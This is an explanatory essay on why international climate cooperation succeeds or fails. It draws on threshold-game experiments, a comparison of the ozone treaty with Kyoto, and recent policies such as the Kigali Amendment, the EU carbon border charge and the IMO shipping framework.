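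The ten groups that knew the threshold contributed 121 euros on average, and all of them reached 120. When groups knew only the odds of each possible threshold, the average fell to 101 euros and two groups reached 120. When they did not know the odds either, the average was 83 euros and no group reached 120. Unknown odds seem to reduce cooperation further, although the difference between the two uncertain versions was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how each group had started.

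Early payments predicted later ones much better than proposals did, presumably because a proposal cost nothing. In the ambiguous version, the group that paid least put in 6 euros in the first round and 26 by the end, while the group that paid most began with 14 and reached 118. Forty per cent of players in that version said they had paid less than planned because others paid little, compared with 3 per cent of players who knew the threshold.

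In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested late warnings with a similar game, played by 240 people at an Australian university. Three of the four versions began with a threshold somewhere between 0 and 240 dollars. In two of those, a surprise message halfway through narrowed the range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
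|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars from the start | 119 | 90% |
| 0 to 240 throughout | 101 | 42% |
| 0 to 240, then 84 to 156 | 109 | 38% |
| 0 to 240, then 108 to 132 | 124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could still be chance, because each version had only ten groups. Groups given the narrower warning would have been completely safe if they had paid a total of 132 dollars, or 22 dollars a player, but only two of the ten paid that much. Most aimed for a total near the middle of the range and accepted a large risk to save each player a couple of dollars.

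As Hurlstone and colleagues point out, threshold uncertainty did less damage in these repeated games than in the single-round chip game. It may not even have caused much free-riding. With a range of 0 to 240, guaranteeing safety would have taken all the money players were trying to protect, so the best plan for the group was to pay about 107 dollars and accept a 44 per cent chance of success. On average, the groups came close to that. The German groups with known odds also came close to their best total of about 100 euros, although selfish players would have paid no more than 40. Repeated rounds apparently let people who were willing to cooperate find each other, at least in groups of six.

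### Whether governments would behave like the students

A game in which ten students buy poker chips differs in several ways from a cabinet's decision on a coal phase-out. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies, of which 92 used only students and 21 included groups of special interest, such as climate policymakers. It concluded that threshold games fit treaty negotiations fairly well, but listed several mismatches. For example, most games start with no history, whereas governments negotiate after decades of disappointing cooperation. Students also spend their own money, while a government has to answer to the industries and voters who would bear the cost.

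Inequality between countries could help or hurt cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three players in each group of six started out richer than the others. The rich players tended to keep paying less, but groups avoided catastrophe much more often when players could announce what they intended to pay. In *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (2020), Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues found in their models that a temperature threshold can hold together a large treaty even among unequal regions. In the published version (2021), the prospects for cooperation were best when the threshold was between 2.5 and 3°C. Europe, the United States and China often had more reason to cooperate because the rest of the world would give up without them. Regions whose departure would not make the others give up were more likely to free-ride. According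 to *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (2025), most economic models of tipping points assume either full cooperation or none, so there is little other theory to compare these results with.

The size of the stakes matters less than who bears the loss and when. A student who gambled on the threshold lost 15 euros within the hour. Losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by about 2 to 7 metres, but Barrett cites estimates that this would take from 300 to more than 1,000 years. A government that cares little about people that far in the future might let the ice sheet melt even if it knew the threshold exactly. In the model, that government's *X*, its own loss from the catastrophe, would be too small to keep it in the treaty.

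The chip game also differs from the Paris Agreement in why contributions fall short. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed a total of 166 chips, pledged 158, and then bought 77, so most of the shortfall came from broken pledges. Under Paris, most of the shortfall comes from pledges that were too weak. That may be because governments expect others to check up on them for years, or because they have to defend a pledge at home before making it.

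The climate may not even have a single threshold. It may have many, at different temperatures and with different victims, and the combined damage from many small jumps can look gradual. Governments named a limit of 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and within a year they were discussing 1.5°C. A limit that governments choose does not deter anyone the way a real threshold would, because nothing in particular happens at 2.01°C. Barrett jokingly suggested solving the problem with a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases.

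### Where the two explanations meet

The chip game comes close to a direct test of the perception explanation. Players bought roughly twice as many chips when they were told where the threshold was, although the prices, the loss and the average threshold stayed the same. As the explanation predicts, their behaviour changed because the harm became easier to see.

The players who failed knew about the danger. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them afterwards, their estimates of the threshold and the loss were about right on average. They held back because a player who bought an expensive chip got back only a fifth of its price. Threshold uncertainty is one kind of hard-to-see harm, and it causes failure by giving players an incentive to free-ride, so here the two explanations describe the same failure. Barrett and Dannenberg call climate change a prisoners' dilemma, "but not for the reasons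 usually given".

Clearer evidence therefore has different effects depending on what it is about. A study linking a flood to climate change may persuade voters that the harm is real, but governments can't use it to work out how much more they can safely emit. Making people more afraid of a catastrophe may not lead countries to cut emissions either, unless the fear is great enough that each country thinks its own small reduction in the risk is worth the money.

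Free-riding doesn't depend on uncertainty, however. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, also had 100 students play the chip game with no catastrophe, so each chip paid everyone 0.05 euros and players knew exactly what it was worth. The group would have done best by buying all 100 cheap chips, but the average group bought 49. An uncertain threshold for catastrophe raised that to 77. Where damage grows with every ton, though, there is no hidden threshold for better science to find, and people who fully understand the harm can still do only about half of what would be best for the group.

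## The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol compared

Damage to the ozone layer looks a lot like climate change, and governments have already dealt with it. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying it. Like greenhouse gases, CFCs came from many countries, stayed in the air for decades and did harm far from their source. Yet the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments have ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

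People who think climate treaties are weak because the harm is hard to see attribute the ozone treaty's success to the ozone hole and the fear of skin cancer. People who blame incentives attribute it to cheap substitutes and to terms that made it costly to stay outside the treaty. The order of events supports both explanations in part, but less than their proponents usually claim.

### From the first warning to the treaty

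In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Nobody had yet observed this loss. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts that an executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel the idea was "purely speculative".

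American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half anyway. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. The next year the agency banned CFCs as propellants except in essential uses, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 per cent.

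Sunstein says shoppers responded so strongly because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans was hardly a sacrifice. The small sacrifice can't be the whole reason. One person's deodorant makes no measurable difference to anybody's risk of cancer, so a purely selfish shopper would not have bothered. But the same shoppers probably wouldn't have made a sacrifice as large as giving up their fridges.

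European governments had the same scientific evidence but did very little. Their voters were less interested, and their chemical companies warned that a ban would destroy tens of thousands of jobs. CFC exports mattered to Britain's trade balance, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols. The United States already had such a ban, so the proposal would have cost it little or nothing, while British companies would have had to change. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

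The science had also become less alarming for a while. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than people had thought. Members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols in 1978 had they known this.

In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The hole grew to the size of the United States. In 1986 a large international assessment concluded that rising CFC use would cause heavy ozone losses, and DuPont announced its support for an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein thinks the company probably changed its position because of progress on substitutes, worries about its reputation, and the prospect of a new market in which American firms had a head start. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty,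 so that production would not move to countries outside it.

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts and the budget office did not. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the skin cancer deaths avoided were worth far more than the controls would cost. The Senate had meanwhile voted 80 to 2 for a freeze, an automatic cut of at least half, and eventually the near-elimination of the chemicals. American negotiators proposed a 95 per cent cut, the Europeans offered a freeze, and in September 1987 they compromised on 50 per cent.

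When negotiators signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, scientists had not settled what caused the ozone hole. The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up, concluded that CFCs were the main cause in March 1988. That was too late to prepare the way for the talks, although Sunstein lists the panel's conclusion among the findings that did. Governments therefore agreed to halve their use of CFCs when they could see the damage but were still unsure of the cause. After Kyoto, they became surer of the cause of climate change but then gave up binding targets.

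#### Pielke's order of events

Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, argued that innovation in substitutes came before regulation and made the treaty possible. In a longer essay for Dialogue Earth, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, he reports that DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. He also disputes that public alarm drove the treaty. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it. Newspapers had published very little about it between 1977 and 1985.

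The poll is evidence against the view that the ozone hole frightened the public into demanding a treaty. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) also questions whether science drove ozone policy as directly as people assume. But Pielke's essay leaves out the aerosol boycott, which is the best evidence that the public mattered. The dates also suggest that having a substitute was not enough. American industry was still fighting new controls in 1983, three years after DuPont's patent. A company has little reason to build factories for a replacement while customers can legally buy the old product for less. Pielke himself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called it a "chicken-and-egg situation" because each side was waiting for the other. The 1978 ban probably helped to break the deadlock, since it gave American companies a reason to look for alternatives and left them with less CFC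 business to lose.

### What the treaty asked for

Rich countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Poorer countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years before making the same cut. India and China had objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. In 1990 the members added a fund in which rich countries paid poorer countries' costs of making the change. By 2007 it had received 2.27 billion dollars.

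Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, identifies several other differences from Kyoto. The ozone treaty's cuts are permanent, whereas Kyoto's targets covered only five years, a small part of a coal-fired power station's life. The ozone treaty also limits consumption as well as production, which makes it harder for a country to appear to be helping by closing its own factories while importing the same chemicals. Every member, rich or poor, must eventually reach the same end point.

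Governments kept tightening the rules. In *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, Parker and Young point out that governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and that every member of the UN eventually joined the treaty.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the ozone treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. Parker and Young estimate that the treaty will prevent about 2.5°C of warming by the end of this century. Without it, the chemicals themselves would have caused 1.7°C of that warming, and the rest would have come from plants absorbing less carbon under stronger ultraviolet light. Governments made these cuts mainly to prevent skin cancer and other damage from ultraviolet light, so they didn't need to see the climate harm more clearly.

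### How the trade ban changed the game

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside it. To see why this matters, suppose that phasing out CFCs costs each of 100 countries 31, and that each phase-out is worth 1 to every country. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, because a country that acts loses 30 whatever the others do, though each would gain 69 if they all acted.

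Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1. A country that stays out loses 1 for each member, while a country that joins pays the 30 and loses 1 for each country still outside.

| Other countries already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 129 | Stay out |
| 50 | 50 | 79 | Stay out |
| 64 | 64 | 65 | Stay out |
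| 65 | 65 | 64 | Join |
| 99 | 99 | 30 | Join |

No country wants to join first, but once 65 have joined, the rest do better by joining and none gains by leaving. The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which countries mostly need some assurance that enough others will join. The Montreal Protocol gave them that assurance by taking effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it.

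The threat of a ban works only if a country would lose more from the ban than it saves by staying outside the treaty. If the country lost only 0.2 for each trading partner, its total loss would be at most 19.8, less than the 30 it saves, and the dilemma would remain. Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett argues that they were, because cutting off trade would keep CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The threat worked so well that members never had to impose the ban.

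There is some statistical evidence that countries followed each other into the Montreal Protocol. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, fitted a model to the dates on which countries ratified, allowing one country's membership to either speed up or delay another's. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, report the result that early members made others more likely to join, and attribute it to the trade restriction. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the effect on non-members, whose remaining market shrank with each new member.

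Linking trade to a public good can also go wrong. In Barrett and Dannenberg's own laboratory experiment, some groups adopted the link if a single player voted for it. These groups adopted it more often than others but coordinated less well, so players could end up with less trade and no public good. Groups that required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point adopted the link less often, but they succeeded more often when they did and earned more overall.

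Trade restrictions would be harder to apply to carbon. A customs officer can identify a fridge that contains CFCs, but can't tell from a steel beam how much coal was burned to make it. The ozone negotiators had also planned to restrict goods made *with* CFCs that no longer contained any, such as some electronics, but dropped the idea after experts judged it not feasible. Under a climate treaty, almost all traded goods would be in that category. Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids the measurement problem by taxing all of a non-member country's exports, but this makes retaliation more likely.

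### What each treaty was worth to the United States

The trade ban mattered most to countries that would not have acted alone. The United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did, according to the estimates that Sunstein collected. The ozone figures come from the EPA at the time of the treaty, and the Kyoto figures come from a 2000 book by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The last row of the table swaps the costs of the two treaties.

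| Billions of dollars (ozone in 1985 dollars, Kyoto in 1990 dollars) | Ozone treaty | Ozone, US acting alone | Kyoto | Kyoto, US acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Cost to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net gain | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |
| Net gain at the other treaty's cost | 3,250 | 1,048 | −9 | −21 |

Most of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from lives saved. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer caused by ozone loss by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Acting alone would have been worthwhile for the United States mainly because it delayed the damage. It would have limited the ozone loss in 2050 to about 10 per cent instead of 16, but by 2100 growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed about half the ozone layer whether or not the United States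 had acted. With the treaty, the expected loss in 2100 was about 1 per cent. Other countries' participation was worth an extra 2.2 trillion dollars to the United States at no extra cost, which explains why it wanted a treaty and not just a domestic law.

The cost of Kyoto was much more contentious. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration predicted that petrol prices would rise by 4 to 6 cents a gallon and that the average family would pay 70 to 110 dollars more a year for energy. The Department of Energy thought petrol might rise by as much as 52 cents a gallon and electricity by 20 to 86 per cent. An industry-funded study, whose figures Sunstein calls "wildly inflated", predicted 2.4 million lost jobs and a cost of 2,700 dollars per household per year. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the cost at 91 billion dollars if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, 325 billion if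 only the countries with targets could trade, and 852 billion without trading. So American politicians were arguing about how much the treaty would cost at least as much as about how much harm climate change would do.

#### Swapping the costs

The United States would still have gained about 3,250 billion dollars from the ozone treaty if it had cost as much as Kyoto, and about 1,048 billion by acting alone. It would still have lost 9 billion from Kyoto at the ozone treaty's cost. The dollars are from different years, but correcting for inflation would change these results by tens of billions at most. Kyoto cost about 15 times as much as the ozone treaty and had about a 300th of its benefit. On these figures, the gap in benefits mattered more than the gap in costs, so cheap substitutes can't fully explain the ozone treaty's success.

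I would not lean on that 9 billion loss too heavily, an economist might say, and with reason.

The swap holds each treaty's benefit fixed, but a cheaper Kyoto would probably have been a different treaty. If cutting emissions had cost a fifteenth as much, China and India might well have accepted targets. Their cuts would have benefited Americans at no extra cost to the United States. If those cuts had doubled the treaty's effect, the American benefit would have risen to about $24 billion, more than the $21 billion cost. Low cost therefore makes a given treaty more attractive and also allows governments to agree on a deeper one.

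The comparison also reveals little about free-riding, which is a problem when a cut is worth making for the world but not for the country that pays for it. The ozone treaty's benefits to the United States would have exceeded its costs even if the country had acted alone. Kyoto, by Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, would have cost the whole world at least 217 billion dollars and brought it only 96 billion in benefits. A government would therefore have had reason to accept the first and refuse the second whether it considered only its own country's interests or the whole world's. Sunstein concludes that neither treaty was a prisoners' dilemma for the United States, though he thinks a better climate treaty might solve one.

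### Why Kyoto's benefit was so low

The estimate of Kyoto's benefit to the United States might have been only 12 billion dollars because analysts missed much of the harm from climate change, because most of that harm would fall on other countries, or because the treaty would do too little to prevent it. Only the first reason fits the view that climate treaties are weak because the harm is hard to see.

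Kyoto's small effect on climate change seems to have mattered most. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that climate change would cost about 4 trillion dollars in present value, and that Kyoto would prevent just over 2 per cent of that. They expected it to lower temperatures in 2100 by 0.03°C. Its targets were modest and didn't cover developing countries, whose emissions were growing, and gases already in the air would keep warming the planet.

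The distribution of harm also mattered. The United States would have received an eighth of Kyoto's 96 billion dollars in worldwide benefits. Warming of 2.5°C would have cost it 0.45 per cent of its GDP, compared with 2.83 per cent for western Europe, 3.91 per cent for Africa and 4.93 per cent for India. China would have lost 0.22 per cent, and Russia would have gained slightly. This pattern fits Europe's greater enthusiasm for the treaty, but not India's refusal to accept a target. Even if the American government had valued benefits to foreigners as highly as benefits to Americans, it would have been weighing 96 billion dollars of benefits against 325 billion of American costs.

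Overlooked harm is harder to measure. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag, then head of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan argued that the damage figures obscure the main reason for cutting emissions, which is to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. They explained that Nordhaus and Boyer had asked experts how likely warming was to destroy a quarter of the world's income, combined the answers into a single probability, and divided the average loss among countries. This turned a small risk of disaster into a modest but certain cost. Orszag and Dinan would rather treat emissions cuts as insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

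They have a point, but the benefit to the United States would have had to be 27 times higher to cover Kyoto's cost. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government estimated that climate change could cost between 5 and 20 per cent of world GDP, several times what most earlier studies had found. Even if that meant ten times the benefit, Kyoto would have been worth 120 billion dollars to the United States, well short of its cost of 325 billion. If Kyoto had cost 21 billion, as the ozone treaty did, that benefit would have far exceeded the cost. Clearer harm and cheaper cuts together might have made Kyoto worthwhile for the United States, though neither would have been enough alone.

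It is somewhat circular to say that America rejected Kyoto because the treaty would achieve so little, since the treaty's ambition was itself a result of bargaining. American negotiators had pushed for a weaker treaty, which would stabilise emissions rather than reduce them and set a later deadline. Developing countries refused targets partly because rich countries had caused most of the problem and had not yet shown that they would cut their own emissions. That explanation still leaves the question of why governments could not agree on a treaty that would achieve more. Free-riding, unclear harm and opposition at home are all possible reasons.

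### Did anyone in Washington do the sums?

In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw, a government official for most of 1992 to 2001, doubts that cost-benefit analysis had much to do with the American position on Kyoto. He says that agencies with different aims and legal duties argued their way to a policy without an agreed estimate to guide them. He favors political explanations: a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, an administration close to the oil industry and suspicious of international law, and a Senate that had stopped approving almost all environmental treaties. President Bush apparently replied that "it wouldn't be cool" when one of Magraw's staff asked him in 2001 why he wouldn't sign Kyoto.

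Magraw also thinks that the numbers were too speculative to guide anybody. Scientists could not say how far temperatures would rise, whether ocean currents might shift or what would happen in any particular place, and the uncertainty about ozone "pales in comparison". He adds that nobody can put a sensible price on damage to cultures or ecosystems. He also objects to analysing Kyoto by itself, because it was meant to be a first step. If rich countries had shown that they could cut emissions, developing countries might have followed.

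Sunstein anticipated some of this. He claimed only that senators had a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little without China and India, not that they consulted a table. He does overstate the Senate's opposition, since it never voted on Kyoto itself. The 95 to 0 resolution came before the treaty existed, and neither Clinton nor Bush submitted the treaty for approval. For ozone, a participant in the administration's internal talks called the Council of Economic Advisers' study "a major break". The evidence that a calculation of national interest shaped policy is therefore much better for ozone than for Kyoto, where domestic politics is at least as strong an explanation.

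The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable either. The EPA counted deaths up to 2165 and used a fairly low discount rate, so it gave future lives nearly as much weight as present ones. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower discount rate would dramatically increase the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Some of the 300-fold gap between the treaties' benefits may come from how economists calculated them.

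### Two cases and many differences

Sunstein warns that he has "only two data points", and the two differ in nearly every way that could matter.

| | Ozone treaty | Kyoto | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Skin cancer and a visible hole | Gradual warming with many effects | Perception |
| American gain from acting alone | Very large | Assumed to be nothing | Incentives |
| Estimated American cost | 21 billion dollars | 91 to 852 billion dollars | Incentives |
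| Countries outside | Lost access to members' markets for CFCs | Lost nothing | Incentives |
| Companies affected | A few chemical firms that could sell the substitutes | Coal, oil, gas and heavy industry | Conflict at home |

The last row may be the most important. As Barrett notes, the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements, and the treaty created a market for those replacements. DuPont could therefore replace the business it lost. A coal company usually can't, because owning a mine gives it no particular advantage in making solar panels. The ozone treaty may have succeeded partly because the companies most likely to oppose it could expect to profit from it.

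Comparing the United States with Europe during the ozone talks leaves fewer differences to account for. Both had the same science and faced a higher risk of skin cancer, yet for a decade they wanted opposite things, roughly in line with what controls would cost their industries. On climate change they swapped positions. By 1997 British emissions were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level, and German emissions were 10 per cent below, largely because East German industry had collapsed after reunification. Their Kyoto targets were therefore easier to meet than they looked, while America's would have been expensive. If Europeans were simply more cautious about environmental risks, they should have been keener than Americans on the ozone treaty too.

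European governments changed their minds soon after signing the ozone treaty, and by 1990 they were asking for a complete end to CFCs. By then the British chemical company ICI had begun to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity. But British public opinion had also turned sharply against CFCs at about the same time, so it's hard to say whether the British government was following its voters or its chemical industry.

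## Other tests: changing the incentives while the harm stays the same

The ozone treaty and Kyoto dealt with different harms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of changing incentives. Four climate policies allow better comparisons, because the harm is climate change in each case but what a country gains or loses by acting differs a great deal. Governments have agreed to cut certain refrigerant gases, put a charge on the carbon in imports, tried to make ships pay for their emissions, and built solar and wind power as it became cheap.

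### Refrigerant gases under the Kigali Amendment

Many companies that gave up CFCs switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali and agreed to cut HFCs under the same treaty. HFC use was then growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the protocol. The office expected that, without limits, HFC emissions would grow from the equivalent of 1.45 gigatons of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 gigatons in 2050.

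The cuts are binding. Rich countries started in 2019 and must be 85 per cent below their baseline by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran and several Arab oil producers start in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

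The Ozone Secretariat notes that substitutes already existed for many, but not all, uses of HFCs. Poorer countries can also draw on the protocol's fund. Members agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund for 2027 to 2029, about half of it left over from earlier years.

#### The American vote

The US Senate has never approved a treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide, but in September 2022 it approved Kigali by 69 votes to 27. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted in favour, though he had mocked Democratic climate policies for years. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to support the amendment and hinted that it would count the vote in its annual ratings of them. The air-conditioning industry had predicted that by 2027 the amendment would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs, raise exports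 by 5 billion dollars and cut imports by nearly 7 billion.

Industry groups also warned that American producers would lose foreign markets if the United States stayed out, because the protocol bans trade with non-members. The ban on HFC trade doesn't begin until 2033, but companies that build chemical plants have to plan that far ahead.

By then American law already required most of what the treaty did, because Congress had ordered a similar phase-down in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which President Trump signed in 2020. The vote is therefore weak evidence that a treaty can change what a country does. It is still good evidence that American politicians will accept binding climate limits when American companies expect to profit from them.

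The position in 2026 is more mixed. In May the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave supermarkets, cold stores and some other users more time to switch (EPA, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). It called the earlier rules costly and overreaching, but accepted that it must carry out the 2020 law unless Congress changes it. Part of the cooling industry wanted to keep the stricter rules. The trade association for equipment distributors objected that the delay would raise demand for HFCs while the supply was shrinking, and would disrupt companies' plans (Contracting Business, *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*). The same administration has left the Paris Agreement and given notice that it is leaving the climate Convention, so greater concern about warming can't explain its reluctant acceptance of HFC limits.

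#### How much Kigali has asked for so far

The first targets for developing countries were easy to meet. A country's limit is its average HFC use in 2020 to 2022, plus 65 per cent of an older allowance for the gases that HFCs were replacing. Legal Daily's *纪念《〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉基加利修正案》通过十周年暨2026年国际保护臭氧层日纪念大会成功召开* (2026), a report on China's official celebration of the amendment's tenth anniversary, states that the country introduced HFC quotas in 2024. Since then, its production has been a total of at least 1.19 gigatons of CO2 equivalent below the treaty limit, and its use at least 0.76 gigatons below. Gaps that large suggest the limits were loose. The formula also rewarded countries for using more HFCs just before the limits began, which may have made the later fall look more impressive.

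One of the gases, HFC-23, has been harder to control. It is mostly an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant, so a factory that destroys it pays for the equipment and gets nothing to sell. Scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reports can account for. At their November 2026 meeting, members asked for more research and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Destroying HFC-23 is fairly cheap, but unlike switching to a substitute, it gives companies little to gain. The gap between measurements and reports fits the incentive explanation, although faulty measurements or poor reporting could account for some of it.

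Kigali had other advantages over a treaty on carbon dioxide. Members already had a fund, a reporting system and three decades of practice at replacing refrigerants. HFCs also come from a small part of the economy, and the chemical companies that made them could sell the replacements, as with CFCs. The harm was arguably a little easier to act on too, because HFCs last about 15 years in the air on average, so cutting them slows warming sooner than cutting carbon dioxide does. But most voters have probably never heard of HFCs, and there were no pictures of their harm like those of the ozone hole, so it is hard to argue that Kigali succeeded because people saw this harm more clearly than the harm from coal.

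### Europe's carbon border charge

Factories in the EU's emissions trading system need permits for their emissions, which gives an advantage to foreign steelmakers whose governments don't charge for emissions. To remove that advantage, the EU now charges importers for the emissions from making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge applies to imports from 1 January 2026, though importers will not buy the first certificates to cover it until 2027. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

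Suppose making a ton of steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide and an EU permit costs 75 euros per ton of carbon dioxide. Once the charge applies in full, an importer will owe 150 euros on each ton of steel. If the exporting country already taxes carbon dioxide at 75 euros a ton, the importer owes nothing, and the 150 euros go to that country's government instead of the EU. The tax therefore costs the exporting country nothing extra on steel sold to Europe.

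A country that exports a tenth of its steel to Europe still bears the full cost of taxing the other nine-tenths. It could tax only its exports, or send Europe the steel from its cleanest mills and sell the rest elsewhere, and its emissions wouldn't need to fall in either case. Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff for reasons like this.

The charge also starts small. EU factories still receive most of their permits free, up to a benchmark for each product, and importers get a matching discount that disappears by 2034. In 2026 the discount covers 97.5 per cent of the benchmark. With a benchmark of 1.5 tons, the importer in the example would pay for about 0.54 tons of carbon dioxide, or 40 euros.

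Several governments acted before anyone had paid a cent.

| | What the government did | Role of the EU charge |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Passed a climate law in 2025 that set up an emissions trading system | A stated reason; about two-fifths of exports go to the EU |
| Serbia | Introduced a small carbon tax in January 2026 | A stated reason, alongside its bid to join the EU |
| Britain | Agreed in 2025 to work towards linking its carbon market with the EU's | A stated reason, since a link could exempt its exporters |
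| China | Added steel, cement and aluminium to its trading system in 2025 | Probably some, but planners had intended to cover more industries before the EU proposed the charge |
| Brazil | Passed a law in 2024 to set up a carbon market | One argument among several; its 2009 climate law already foresaw such a market |
| India | Began setting up a carbon credit market in 2023 | Unclear; it built on an older energy-saving scheme, and the government opposes the charge |

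The link is most convincing for Turkey, Serbia and Britain, which sell a lot to the EU and said they were responding to the charge. But two of them also want to join the EU or have closer ties with it for other reasons. Carbon pricing was already spreading before the EU proposed the charge in 2021, and nobody can observe what these countries would have done without the charge.

The charge seems to have persuaded some governments to adopt a carbon price, but they haven't matched the EU's, and their prices are mostly low so far. Serbia's tax is only a few euros a ton, and a Chinese permit has usually cost less than a fifth of a European one. The number of permits in China also rises with output, so total emissions can keep growing.

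It has also caused the kind of resistance that Nordhaus's model left out. Russia opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and China and India have repeatedly attacked the charge at climate talks. In August 2025, as part of a wider trade deal, the EU promised the United States that it would look for more flexibility in applying the rules.

### The shipping framework

Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and national pledges under the Paris Agreement don't cover international shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, agreed in 2023 to aim for net-zero emissions by about 2050. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that would make ships pay if they missed the targets.

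The rules would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which emit 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025). Each ship would have to lower the emissions per unit of energy in its fuel. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, describes two targets and the charges for missing them. The easier target rises from a 4 per cent reduction in 2028 to 30 per cent in 2035, and the harder one from 17 to 43 per cent. A ship would pay 100 dollars for each ton of emissions between the two targets and 380 dollars for each ton by which it missed the easier one.

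A ship that kept burning ordinary fuel oil in 2028 would pay 380 dollars a ton on 4 per cent of its emissions and 100 dollars a ton on another 13 per cent, an average of about 28 dollars a ton across all its emissions. Producing and burning a ton of fuel oil causes a little under 4 tons of emissions, so the charge would add roughly 110 dollars to the price of a ton of fuel.

Clean fuel costs far more than that. In September 2025, fuel oil cost 484 dollars a ton in Singapore, while the same energy from sustainable methanol cost 1,897 dollars, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Most shipowners would have paid the charge at first, unless they could find cheaper fuels or earn a large reward from the framework's fund. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the framework to cut emissions to only 10 per cent below their 2008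 level by 2030, half the IMO's minimum goal. Many in the industry hoped that a firm carbon price would increase production of clean fuels and lower their price.

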